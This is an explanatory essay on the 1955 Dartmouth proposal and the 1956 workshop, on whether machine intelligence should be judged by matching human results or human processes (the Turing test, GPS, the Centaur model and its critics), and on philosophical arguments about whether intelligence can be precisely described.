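# The Dartmouth proposal and human performance as the measure of machine intelligence

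## What did the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 say?

The Dartmouth proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In it, the American scientists John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for funds to bring about ten researchers together for a summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the plan on the Dartmouth conjecture, the premise that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

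Seventy years later, claims that a machine has general intelligence, meaning an ability to handle many different kinds of task including new ones, usually rest on its doing as well as people in mathematics, programming, law and other fields. These claims rely on the breadth standard, the view that we should judge whether a machine is intelligent by whether it matches human performance across many fields. The conjecture is about what is possible, while the breadth standard is a rule for judging machines that already exist, so a person can accept either without the other. Someone might think that science will some day describe all of intelligence and still find test scores poor evidence that a machine is intelligent, or might trust the scores and doubt that anybody will ever write the description.

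Of the five technical terms defined here, only "program" and "neural network" have counterparts in the Dartmouth proposal, which discusses programming and "neuron nets". A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. A neural network is a system of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with people. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, but most describe a machine with general intelligence at least equal to a person's.

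### The request

The proposal is dated 31 August 1955. The typescript had 17 pages and a title page, according to the reprint in *AI Magazine* (2006). Five pages set out the plan, and the rest give the authors' qualifications and what each hoped to work on.

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information. Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in a net of nerve cells. Rochester managed information research at IBM. He and another engineer had designed the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had worked on differential equations and the theory of computing machines.

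The summer workshop was McCarthy's idea. His short memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) traces it to a summer study on a defence topic by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which people had judged a success. He thought that several researchers working full time on machine intelligence for a summer might make real progress. He spent the summer of 1955 in Rochester's department at IBM, and from there he and Rochester got Minsky and Shannon to join, as he recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006).

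The Dartmouth proposal requested $13,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. More than half of that was for six salaries of $1,200 each, for academics whose employers would not be paying them. The budget items add up to $13,000, and the text does not account for the other $500. The foundation granted $7,500, according to McCarthy and the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors.

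### The conjecture, phrase by phrase

In mathematics, a conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but has not proved. McCarthy and colleagues offered no argument for their conjecture. They took it as the study's working assumption and moved on immediately.

The conjecture covers "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", but the proposal neither defines intelligence nor lists its features. A reader cannot tell whether a sense of humour or moral judgement counts. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because if someone names something that no machine can do, a defender can reply that it was never a feature of intelligence.

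The word "every" also promises less than it seems to. For each feature, the conjecture asserts that some machine could simulate that feature. It does not assert that one machine could simulate them all. With F for features and M for machines, the 1955 wording has the form

∀F ∃M (M simulates F),

and the stronger claim would be

∃M ∀F (M simulates F).

The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but not the reverse. A separate machine for each feature, such as one for chess and another for translation, would satisfy the sentence as it stands. One computer can store many programs, but something would still have to choose among them and combine their results. Perhaps choosing and combining are also features of intelligence, in which case the conjecture covers them too. The proposal does not discuss this.

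"In principle" means that the conjecture sets no limit on time or cost. It would still be true if the description took a thousand years to write, so a disappointing summer could not count against it. The proposal separately forecasts that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer, and that forecast could turn out to be wrong. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy called the hope of substantial progress in a summer "very much over optimistic".

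The Dartmouth proposal's conjecture requires that each feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. For example, someone would first state exactly what it is to form a concept, and a machine would then follow that statement. Whether the conjecture is true depends on whether a precise enough description always exists. The proposal granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for many of the higher functions of the brain, but it said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

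"Simulate" is the loosest word in the sentence. It can mean reproducing an inner process step by step or only reaching the same outward result, and the rest of the sentence fits either meaning.

### The seven problems

From the conjecture the authors went on to four aims. Machines were to use language, form concepts, solve problems of kinds that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Seven problems for study followed:

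1. **Automatic computers.** How can people write programs that make full use of the machines they already have?
2. **Programming a computer to use a language.** Does much of human thought consist of handling words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, and can one make that idea exact?
3. **Neuron nets.** How should one arrange a set of hypothetical nerve cells so that they form concepts?
4. **Theory of the size of a calculation.** How can one measure the efficiency of a calculation, so as to exclude the method of trying every possible answer in turn?
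5. **Self-improvement.** By what schemes could a machine improve itself, and can one study the matter abstractly?
6. **Abstractions.** What types of abstraction are there, and how could a machine form them from sensory and other data?
7. **Randomness and creativity.** Is creative thinking just competent thinking with some randomness in it, under the guidance of intuition?

The list is mixed. The second and third problems both largely concern how a machine could form generalisations, the second through words and rules and the third through networks. They overlap because the proposal treats forming a generalisation as admitting a new word, along with rules connecting the sentences that contain it to other sentences. It expresses no preference between the two approaches. The fourth problem is pure mathematics, and Shannon and McCarthy already had partial results on it. The seventh is a guess,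 which the proposal calls "clearly incomplete". It presents the seven problems only as "some aspects" of the overall problem, and they do not include bodily movement or dealing with other people.

The Dartmouth proposal contains no test of success for the project. The closest it comes is in the fourth problem, which calls a problem well-defined if one can check mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. That is a way to test an answer, but it leaves open how to recognise an intelligent machine. The proposal does refer to people, whose brain functions and habits of thought the researchers hoped to reproduce, and who alone could solve certain kinds of problem. But it does not require a machine to do anything as well as a person, whether an average adult or an expert, or require one machine to do everything. The researchers hoped for an advance on "one or more of these problems", so a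 good result on neuron nets alone would have been enough.

McCarthy said in 2006 that he had hoped at Dartmouth for a breakthrough "towards human-level AI". The phrase is not in the 1955 proposal. Its later use may have influenced his memory, or he may have hoped for more than he chose to put in a grant application.

### The summer of 1956

Participants were to circulate their earlier work in advance and then hold regular seminars, with time left for individual research and small groups. The workshop lasted about eight weeks from mid-June. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who wanted to convince the others of the importance of machine learning, stayed throughout. Some of the people McCarthy had invited never came, and nearly all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. According to *The Dartmouth Conference*, there was no real joint work. Those who already worked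 on machine intelligence kept to their own approaches, and those who mainly worked on other things did not take it up.

McCarthy partly blamed the funding, which was too small and arrived only in December 1955, when most people had already made plans for the summer. In 2006, he thought the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them".

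He wrote the 1987 memoir from memory and got at least one detail wrong, giving the request to the foundation as $15,000. But his account of the scattered visits matches the records. Judith Hertog, writing in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, describes conference notes in the college's archive which show that some visitors stayed only a few hours. One of them was the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who came to discuss his view that the brain is a Turing machine, a mathematical idealisation of a computer. Afterwards McCarthy drew up a mailing list, which survives with a complete copy of the proposal, and promised the people on it a report on the summer, but nobody wrote it.

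Most participants brought theories, and McCarthy remembered only two sets of results from computer programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems. Alex Bernstein of IBM was still writing a third program, for chess.

The Logic Theorist tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems were in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if". The program worked backwards from the formula it had to prove. It first tried substitution, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the formula by replacing variables with other expressions. If it found none, it could try detachment or chaining. In detachment, to prove *q*, it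 looked for a known theorem of the form "*p* implies *q*" and then tried to prove *p*. In chaining, to prove "*p* implies *r*", it looked for a known theorem "*p* implies *q*" and then tried to prove "*q* implies *r*". It applied the same methods to each new problem. Because new problems multiply quickly, the 1956 version stopped taking on more of them after about 50 attempts at substitution.

The program is best known for proving 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of the *Principia*. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) traces that result to later runs on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at RAND, rather than to the workshop. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) describes those runs. When Newell and Simon visited Dartmouth for a few days, their program did not yet fully run on any computer. They had written it in a notation for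 an abstract machine that nobody had built, and had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acting as the components. The first proof by machine came in August 1956.

Seventy years later, Moews repaired the 1956 listing and got it to run, probably for the first time on a computer. One routine, for instance, never finished because it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that same variable. The people who had earlier carried out the steps by hand may well have corrected such errors without noticing.

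The program proved the 38 theorems as separate exercises rather than as one long derivation, since on each of the 52 it could use all the preceding theorems in the book, including those it had failed to prove. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves pointed out that its methods could not prove at least one of the 52, number 2.13. The program did find a shorter proof than the one in the *Principia* for theorem 2.85, which is not among the 52. Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted.

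Some later work grew out of the meeting. Minsky suggested that a program for proving theorems in geometry should attempt only statements that are true in a diagram, and Herbert Gelernter at IBM had built such a program by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of storing formulas as lists from Newell, Simon and Shaw, but he disliked their programming language and in 1958 began his own, Lisp. The participants did not agree on method or on any general theory. But James Moor, in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006), a report on the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, concluded that they shared a vision that computers can perform intelligent tasks. According to notes that Chao and Aggarwal took at the *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), McCarthy said that the workshop's symbolic role in establishing the field had mattered more than its results, and that he had not expected this.

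### The name

McCarthy gave different explanations at different times for choosing the term "artificial intelligence". The one he gave most often concerns *Automata Studies*, a volume of papers that he and Shannon had been collecting since 1952. Shannon wanted a modest title that did not suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy was then disappointed that many of the papers they received had little to do with making machines behave intelligently. For the summer project, he wanted a name that would "nail the flag to the mast" and keep the participants' attention on the subject.

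He gave another motive for the name in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He had chosen it partly to get away from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, as a guru nor to have to argue with him. He told the Computer History Museum, "I had to call it something". He also vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before, but he never managed to find out where.

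These explanations are compatible, and all date from three decades or more after the event. None concerns matching human beings. Not everyone accepted the name. Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years, and Trenchard More, who took some of the best notes of the summer, said in 2006 that he had never liked "artificial" or "intelligence" as a term for the field.

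## Were machines to think as people do, or only to do as well?

In the Dartmouth conjecture, "simulate" could mean that a machine must go through roughly the same steps as a person, or only that it must get the same result. A schoolchild might add 57 and 68 by carrying a ten, while a calculator adds them in binary. Both get 125, so the calculator simulates the child only in the second sense.

### The imitation game

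Five years before the Dartmouth proposal, the British mathematician Alan Turing had suggested judging machines by results. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he set aside the question "Can machines think?" because neither "machine" nor "think" had a clear definition, and replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help.

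Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now know, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Some recent language models have passed tests of this kind.

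Only the typed answers count in Turing's imitation game. Turing saw that this could be unfair to a machine, which might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. He considered this a strong objection, but not one to worry about if a machine could play the game well. McCarthy took the same view half a century later in *Basic Questions* (2007), which calls the test "one-sided". He thought a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't know enough about people to imitate them. Some philosophers deny that passing shows intelligence, because they hold that imitating thought is not thinking.

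Turing gave some thought to process as well. He suggested building a machine that could play the game by writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, because an adult's mind also comes from an initial state, an education and other experience. A researcher can therefore judge machines by results alone and still believe the best way to build them is to copy people.

### The four research statements

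Rochester's statement of his research plan sets out the choice most plainly of the four in the Dartmouth proposal. He wanted a machine that would show originality, and he started from the psychologist Kenneth Craik's suggestion that the brain builds little engines which simulate the environment. The engine predicts what an action would lead to, and if the prediction matches the goal, the person acts. On a problem that nobody has yet solved, the engine is slightly wrong, and the person needs a hunch. Rochester believed that hunches involve controlled randomness. A calculator that executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps would soon produce chaos, but a sleepy or slightly drunk person makes errors of speech that almost make sense.

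Rochester saw two reasonable ways to get this into a machine. Researchers could find out how the brain does it and copy that, or they could take a class of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, perhaps after generations. Most of his own effort had gone into the brain. But when he and others simulated nets of nerve cells on a computer, they found too many unknown links between the activity of the cells and the solving of problems, so he planned to try writing a program for some limited class of problems next. He was moving from process towards results for the practical reason that science knew too little about the brain.

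Minsky began with a machine that learns by trial and error from signals of success and failure. Such a machine is easy to design, he wrote, but in a complicated environment it progresses only by "painfully slow steps" unless it can form abstractions. It needs abstractions of both what it senses and what it does, and these must fit together so that it can predict the new situation an action would produce. Minsky hoped that the machine would thus build an abstract model of its environment. Given a problem, it could explore solutions inside the model before trying anything outside, and its outward experiments would then look clever. Minsky's proposal describes an inner process and resembles Craik's engines, but he did not say that the machine had to use the same process as people.

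Shannon proposed to develop a series of theoretical environments, each with a "brain model" adapted to it. The early environments would be simple and indifferent to the machine rather than hostile, and he would work up by easy stages towards proving theorems, writing music and playing chess. He took this order from people, whose brains adapt first to the simpler aspects of their surroundings, but his emphasis was on describing the environment as a mathematical structure. His second proposed topic was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts.

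McCarthy wanted to study how language is related to intelligence. He doubted that trial and error applied directly to sensations and movements would ever produce complicated behaviour. People seem to handle complicated matters by trial and error in language, making conjectures and testing them. English had advantages over the formal languages of the time: arguments in it can be short, its users can refer to themselves and to their progress on a problem, and a complete formulation of it would include rules of conjecture as well as rules of proof. McCarthy hoped to construct an artificial language with these properties, in which short English arguments would have short counterparts, and to use it to program a machine that could learn to play games well.

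Rochester, Shannon and McCarthy all took hints from people, but none of the four authors wrote that a machine would fail if it reached its results in a way that people don't. They disagreed about where to look for ideas, and Rochester's own views on this were inconsistent.

### A definition from the mailing list

The definition of the artificial intelligence problem as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human ..." comes from McCarthy's mailing list, although writers often attribute it to the proposal. If it were in the proposal, it would settle that machines were only to do as well as people, since it mentions only behaviour. Some copies of the proposal reprint the list directly after McCarthy and colleagues' research statements. The list is later than the proposal, because it describes its members as including people who had already taken part in the project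 or visited it.

McCarthy also limited the definition to "the present purpose", which was to decide who should receive documents. It is too broad for most other purposes. If a person multiplied two ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second, people would call that intelligent, so a pocket calculator would meet the definition.

The idea was still popular. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), a collection of quotations, includes a definition with almost the same wording from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. It also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who in 1977 defined the field as the use of programs to cast light on "intelligence in general and human thought in particular". A program that gave the right answers in an inhuman way would have met only part of Boden's aim.

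McCarthy's own later position fits neither reading exactly, because he wanted to know how intelligence works but did not think the human way was the only one. In a 1974 review, which Rapaport also quotes, he wanted researchers to study problem-solving processes independently of how animals or humans carry them out. In *Basic Questions* he wrote that AI need not confine itself to "methods that are biologically observable", and that simulating human intelligence was not its usual aim. But he was not satisfied with results alone. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding, and he took this as evidence that their designers did not understand the mechanisms needed to play chess efficiently.

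### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon did set out to match the human process. After the Logic Theorist, they and Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose main method they called means-ends analysis. The program compares its current state with the goal and picks out a difference. It then searches a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot apply the operation yet, making the operation applicable becomes a new goal, which the program handles in the same way.

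In *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon compared the program with an engineering student who was working on the same exercise. The task was to turn

(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)

into

not (not-Q and P)

by using a list of permitted rules. The exercise belongs to symbolic logic, but the student did not know that and treated it as a puzzle with symbols. At one point GPS was trying to use rule 7, which turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)". One step went as follows:

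1. **Goal.** Apply rule 7 to the whole expression.
2. **Difference.** Rule 7 needs an "or" in the left-hand bracket, which has "implies" instead.
3. **Operation.** For a wrong connective, try rule 6, which turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B".
4. **Result.** "R implies not-P" becomes "not-R or not-P", and the program returns to rule 7.

The right-hand bracket also had "implies", so GPS treated it the same way and got "R or Q". Rule 7 still did not fit, because one bracket now contained not-R and the other R.

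The experimenters recorded every remark the student made while thinking aloud. Like GPS, the student first considered dropping one of the brackets, then looked for a way to get rid of "implies", chose rule 6 in the hope of using rule 7 afterwards, and got stuck on the sign of R. But the student changed both brackets at once, whereas GPS changed them one after the other. The student then looked back and decided that it would have been better to change only the left-hand bracket. GPS had no way to reconsider a step like this.

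Comparing the program's record with the student's is a much harder test than comparing answers. A program that tried every sequence of rules until one worked would reach the right expression, but its record would look nothing like the student's. The test is still limited, because people do not say everything they think and the detailed comparison covers one student and a few minutes of work. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also studied transcripts of this kind while designing GPS, so some of the agreement came from the design. But anyone who doubts that GPS solves the exercise as people do can point to the line where the two records differ.

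### Centaur

Newell later argued that psychology needed unified theories, each covering many kinds of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took up that aim with a very different kind of program. They made their model, Centaur, by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a set of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as text. The data contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers left Llama's original connections unchanged and trained only added ones, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a person's response, so it learned to predict what people chose rather than how the instructions continued.

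Their measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood. If a model gives probability *p* to the choice that a person actually made, its score for that choice is −log *p*, and the researchers average the scores. Lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, since e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and, where they could, with models that psychologists had designed for the particular kind of experiment:

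| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar two-step game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the two-step game, a player chooses a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, then makes a second choice there that may yield treasure. The new story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. On familiar experiments, Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one case. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of people playing the two-step game better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data.

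### Predicting choices and explaining them

In all four tests in the table, Centaur was given a person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* how much this helps. Suppose one of two slot machines pays better for fifty rounds and then the other does, and a player switches once, shortly after the change. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong about the switch and right nearly everywhere else. But if the same model plays by itself, it never switches.

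They therefore let Centaur play by itself. In some runs of this game it stayed with the first slot machine to the end, and Llama without the extra training adapted better. They compared these results with a simple learning model, not with people. They did use human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, players have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by keeping to an old rule and by failing to keep using the right one.

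Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, with better results. On the horizon task, a gambling game in which people explore more when they have more rounds left, its average reward was 54.12 against 52.78 for people, and it explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect of the remaining rounds on Centaur's play in the same task. Binz's team examined average reward and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova's followed the share of best choices from round to round. That difference may explain part of the conflict, but it also means that Centaur could match people's average reward while playing differently.

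Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. On four tasks they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four. Even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices, it did better on two. They concluded that it relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. The order to answer "J" is a doubtful test. Centaur learned to predict what a person did next, and the record it was given showed a person who was not answering "J" every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. The deletions are stronger evidence, though Centaur predicted best with the original text, so the rest of the text helped it somewhat. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute,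 commenting in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

Other critics tested Centaur under conditions that no person could cope with. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Cathleen O'Grady reported these results in a news story for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). The Bowers group's paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), argues that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. It adds that psychologists would learn little from Centaur even if it behaved like a person in such tests, because "successful prediction does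 not imply successful explanation".

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) explained in *Not Even Wrong* why the missing limits matter to a theory. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict data showing this as readily as it learns real data, so its success with real data does not explain why human memory works as it does. Unified theories in Newell's sense, such as the computer model Soar, do specify mechanisms and so exclude some behaviour.

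Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, listed four mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people in the two-step game, and credited Centaur with only one of them, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. Centaur has no human-like limit on memory, does not adjust its connections as it plays, and does not explicitly combine the chances of reaching each planet with the value of being there.

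They also tried to show by experiment that a good fit does not require special training on human choices. Five general language models, given a file about the game's rewards, scored between about 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. This was weak evidence, because when the team withheld the current round's reward from the file, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that tossing a coin gives. But the argument does not depend on the experiment, since different mechanisms can always produce the same choices.

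Centaur's developers have not published a direct reply to these critics, and they did not answer Live Science's questions before its article appeared. But Binz and colleagues had already described how a model that explains nothing might help people find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules. The formula's score improved from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure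 of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Binz, Rmus and colleagues then automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025).

This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless to psychology. But the critics' main point still holds, because the explanation is in the short formula, which anyone can read and dispute, and Centaur only showed where the formula was wrong. The comparison of GPS with the engineering student covered only a few minutes, but it is still more informative than ten million predicted choices as evidence that a machine goes through the same steps as a person.

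A larger collection of experiments, Psych-201, has since followed, with 208,021 participants and more data on children and on different cultures. The title of the paper that introduced it, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), states the paper's main finding. Post-training is the stage in which a language model is further trained as an assistant, so developers' work to make a model more capable may also make it less like the people whose tasks it takes on.

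## Can every feature of intelligence be described precisely enough for a machine?

McCarthy and colleagues gave no argument for the Dartmouth conjecture, but its wording suggests this one:

1. Intelligence is a set of features, such as learning, using language and forming concepts.
2. For each feature, a precise description is possible.
3. Anyone who has a precise description of something can, in principle, program a computer to simulate it.
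4. So a computer can, in principle, simulate each feature of intelligence.

Critics have mostly not disputed the first premise. Abilities overlap, but a defender of the conjecture can count any combination of them as another feature. Getting a joke, for example, takes language, general knowledge and some idea of what other people expect. The third premise is fairly secure once "precise description" has a definite meaning, so the dispute is over the second.

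### From a description to a program

The proposal contains a version of the third premise. In its paragraph on automatic computers, it states that if a machine can do a job, a computer can be programmed to simulate that machine. Turing had proved something close to this in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, and looks up each move in a finite table of instructions. Turing showed that a single Turing machine, given any other's table as input, can do everything the other machine does. An ordinary computer can do the same if it has enough memory.

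The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the further claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person could work out with pencil and paper by following definite instructions, without any ingenuity. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "definite instructions" is not a mathematical term. The evidence is that Church and Turing started from very different definitions in 1936 and arrived at the same class of calculations, that later definitions produced the same class, and that nobody has found a counterexample.

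But a description can be precise without being a set of instructions. For example, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever is precise, yet it follows from Turing's work of 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. The third premise therefore holds only for descriptions that amount to a step-by-step procedure. The argument works only if the second premise means that every feature of intelligence can be described by such a procedure, so it depends almost entirely on that premise.

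The second premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that a procedure exists, even if nobody ever finds it, or that people could find it and write it down. Rapaport, who takes the affirmative side in *Will AI Succeed?*, defends a Cognitive Computability Thesis, the claim that cognition is computable. That claim requires only that a procedure exists. The Dartmouth researchers needed to be able to find the procedure, because they wanted to write programs.

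### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing had already answered one attack on the second premise in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, under the heading "the argument from informality of behaviour". The attack starts from the fact that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but what if a fault makes both appear together? It is perhaps safest to stop, but that decision could cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that a complete set of rules seems impossible, even for traffic lights. He objected to what people concluded from it:

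1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, people would be machines.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

This argument has the form "if R then M; not R; so not M", which is invalid. By the same reasoning, a cat is not an animal, because all dogs are animals and a cat is not a dog. The argument does not rule out a machine that has no rules of conduct. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, though logic textbooks would now call it denying the antecedent.

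Turing suspected that people missed the mistake because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and his example was "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing thought that any machine must obey laws of behaviour, so the argument becomes valid if it is about them instead. But then its second premise has no support. It is easy to see that people lack complete rules of conduct, whereas only scientific observation could find laws of behaviour, and no amount of unsuccessful searching would prove that there are none.

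Turing supported this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. The program used only 1,000 units of storage, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone who saw only the replies might well wrongly conclude that no rule produced them.

Turing's reply defeats an argument against the second premise but gives no reason to believe the premise. The laws he had in mind also differ from the description the Dartmouth group wanted. A simulation of every cell in a driver's body would follow exact laws and might stop at red lights, but its programmers could have built it without knowing anything about driving.

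### Dreyfus, Polanyi and the cyclist

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against the second premise in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that researchers' optimism rested on four assumptions, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a woman cycles to work through a busy town.

- **The biological assumption** is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on-off switches. On this view, the cyclist's nerve cells work like the parts of a digital computer.
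- **The psychological assumption** is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain is made of. The cyclist would be unconsciously calculating how far to turn the handlebars. Newell and Simon's work relied on this assumption, and they later developed it into the physical symbol system hypothesis.
- **The epistemological assumption** is that somebody could state her skill as formal rules that would reproduce it, even if she doesn't use those rules herself.
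- **The ontological assumption** is that everything she needs to know about the town consists of separate facts, each of which means the same in any context, so that a programmer could list them.

The conjecture requires the epistemological assumption, which more or less restates the second premise. It requires the psychological assumption only if a machine has to go through the same steps as a person, and it does not require the biological one. A programmer who writes the description as a list of facts and rules also needs the ontological assumption.

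Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, had used cycling to show how little people can say about their own skills. According to his *Personal Knowledge* (1958), a cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes her upright again. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In modern notation, with lean θ, speed v, radius of the curve r and gravitational acceleration g,

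1/r = g tan θ / v².

At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius of the turn is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula. Polanyi added that it would not help a learner, because nobody can do the calculation while riding and the formula leaves out other things that matter in practice. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote more generally that "we can know more than we can tell".

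Polanyi's point counts against trying to get the description by asking people how they do things, but it counts much less against the conjecture. The formula is a law of behaviour in Turing's sense, and it is exact even though the cyclist has never heard of it. Engineers have built riderless bicycles that balance by calculating steering corrections, so a machine can have this skill even though people cannot explain how they do it.

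Dreyfus's argument about context is harder to answer. When a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, a cyclist brakes because a child may be chasing it. A programmer could add the rule "brake if a ball appears", but the rule would be wrong on a beach path, or when the ball is blowing along an empty road. Each exception needs a further rule about when it applies, and that rule will have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation where some things matter to them and others don't.

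The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to work out what a new event changes and what it leaves unchanged. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restated this and other objections in terms of the theory of computation. Computers cannot in general solve the frame problem exactly, because the work grows too quickly. But Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so a machine might need only shortcuts as good as theirs. The same answer works against Dreyfus's regress, which gives good reason to expect trouble for anyone who writes the rules by hand but doesn't show that no procedure could cope with the ball.

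### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the second premise. They hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems, and no model we can produce will capture the behaviour of such systems. They stress that people act in open-ended, non-ergodic surroundings. "Non-ergodic" roughly means that a long record of the past is not a reliable sample of the future.

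Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith often reply with the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They argue that a brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith find serious problems with this reply, and they are right that it needs more than the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is about what a person can calculate by following instructions, while the principle is a claim about physics, so someone could consistently accept the first and doubt the second.

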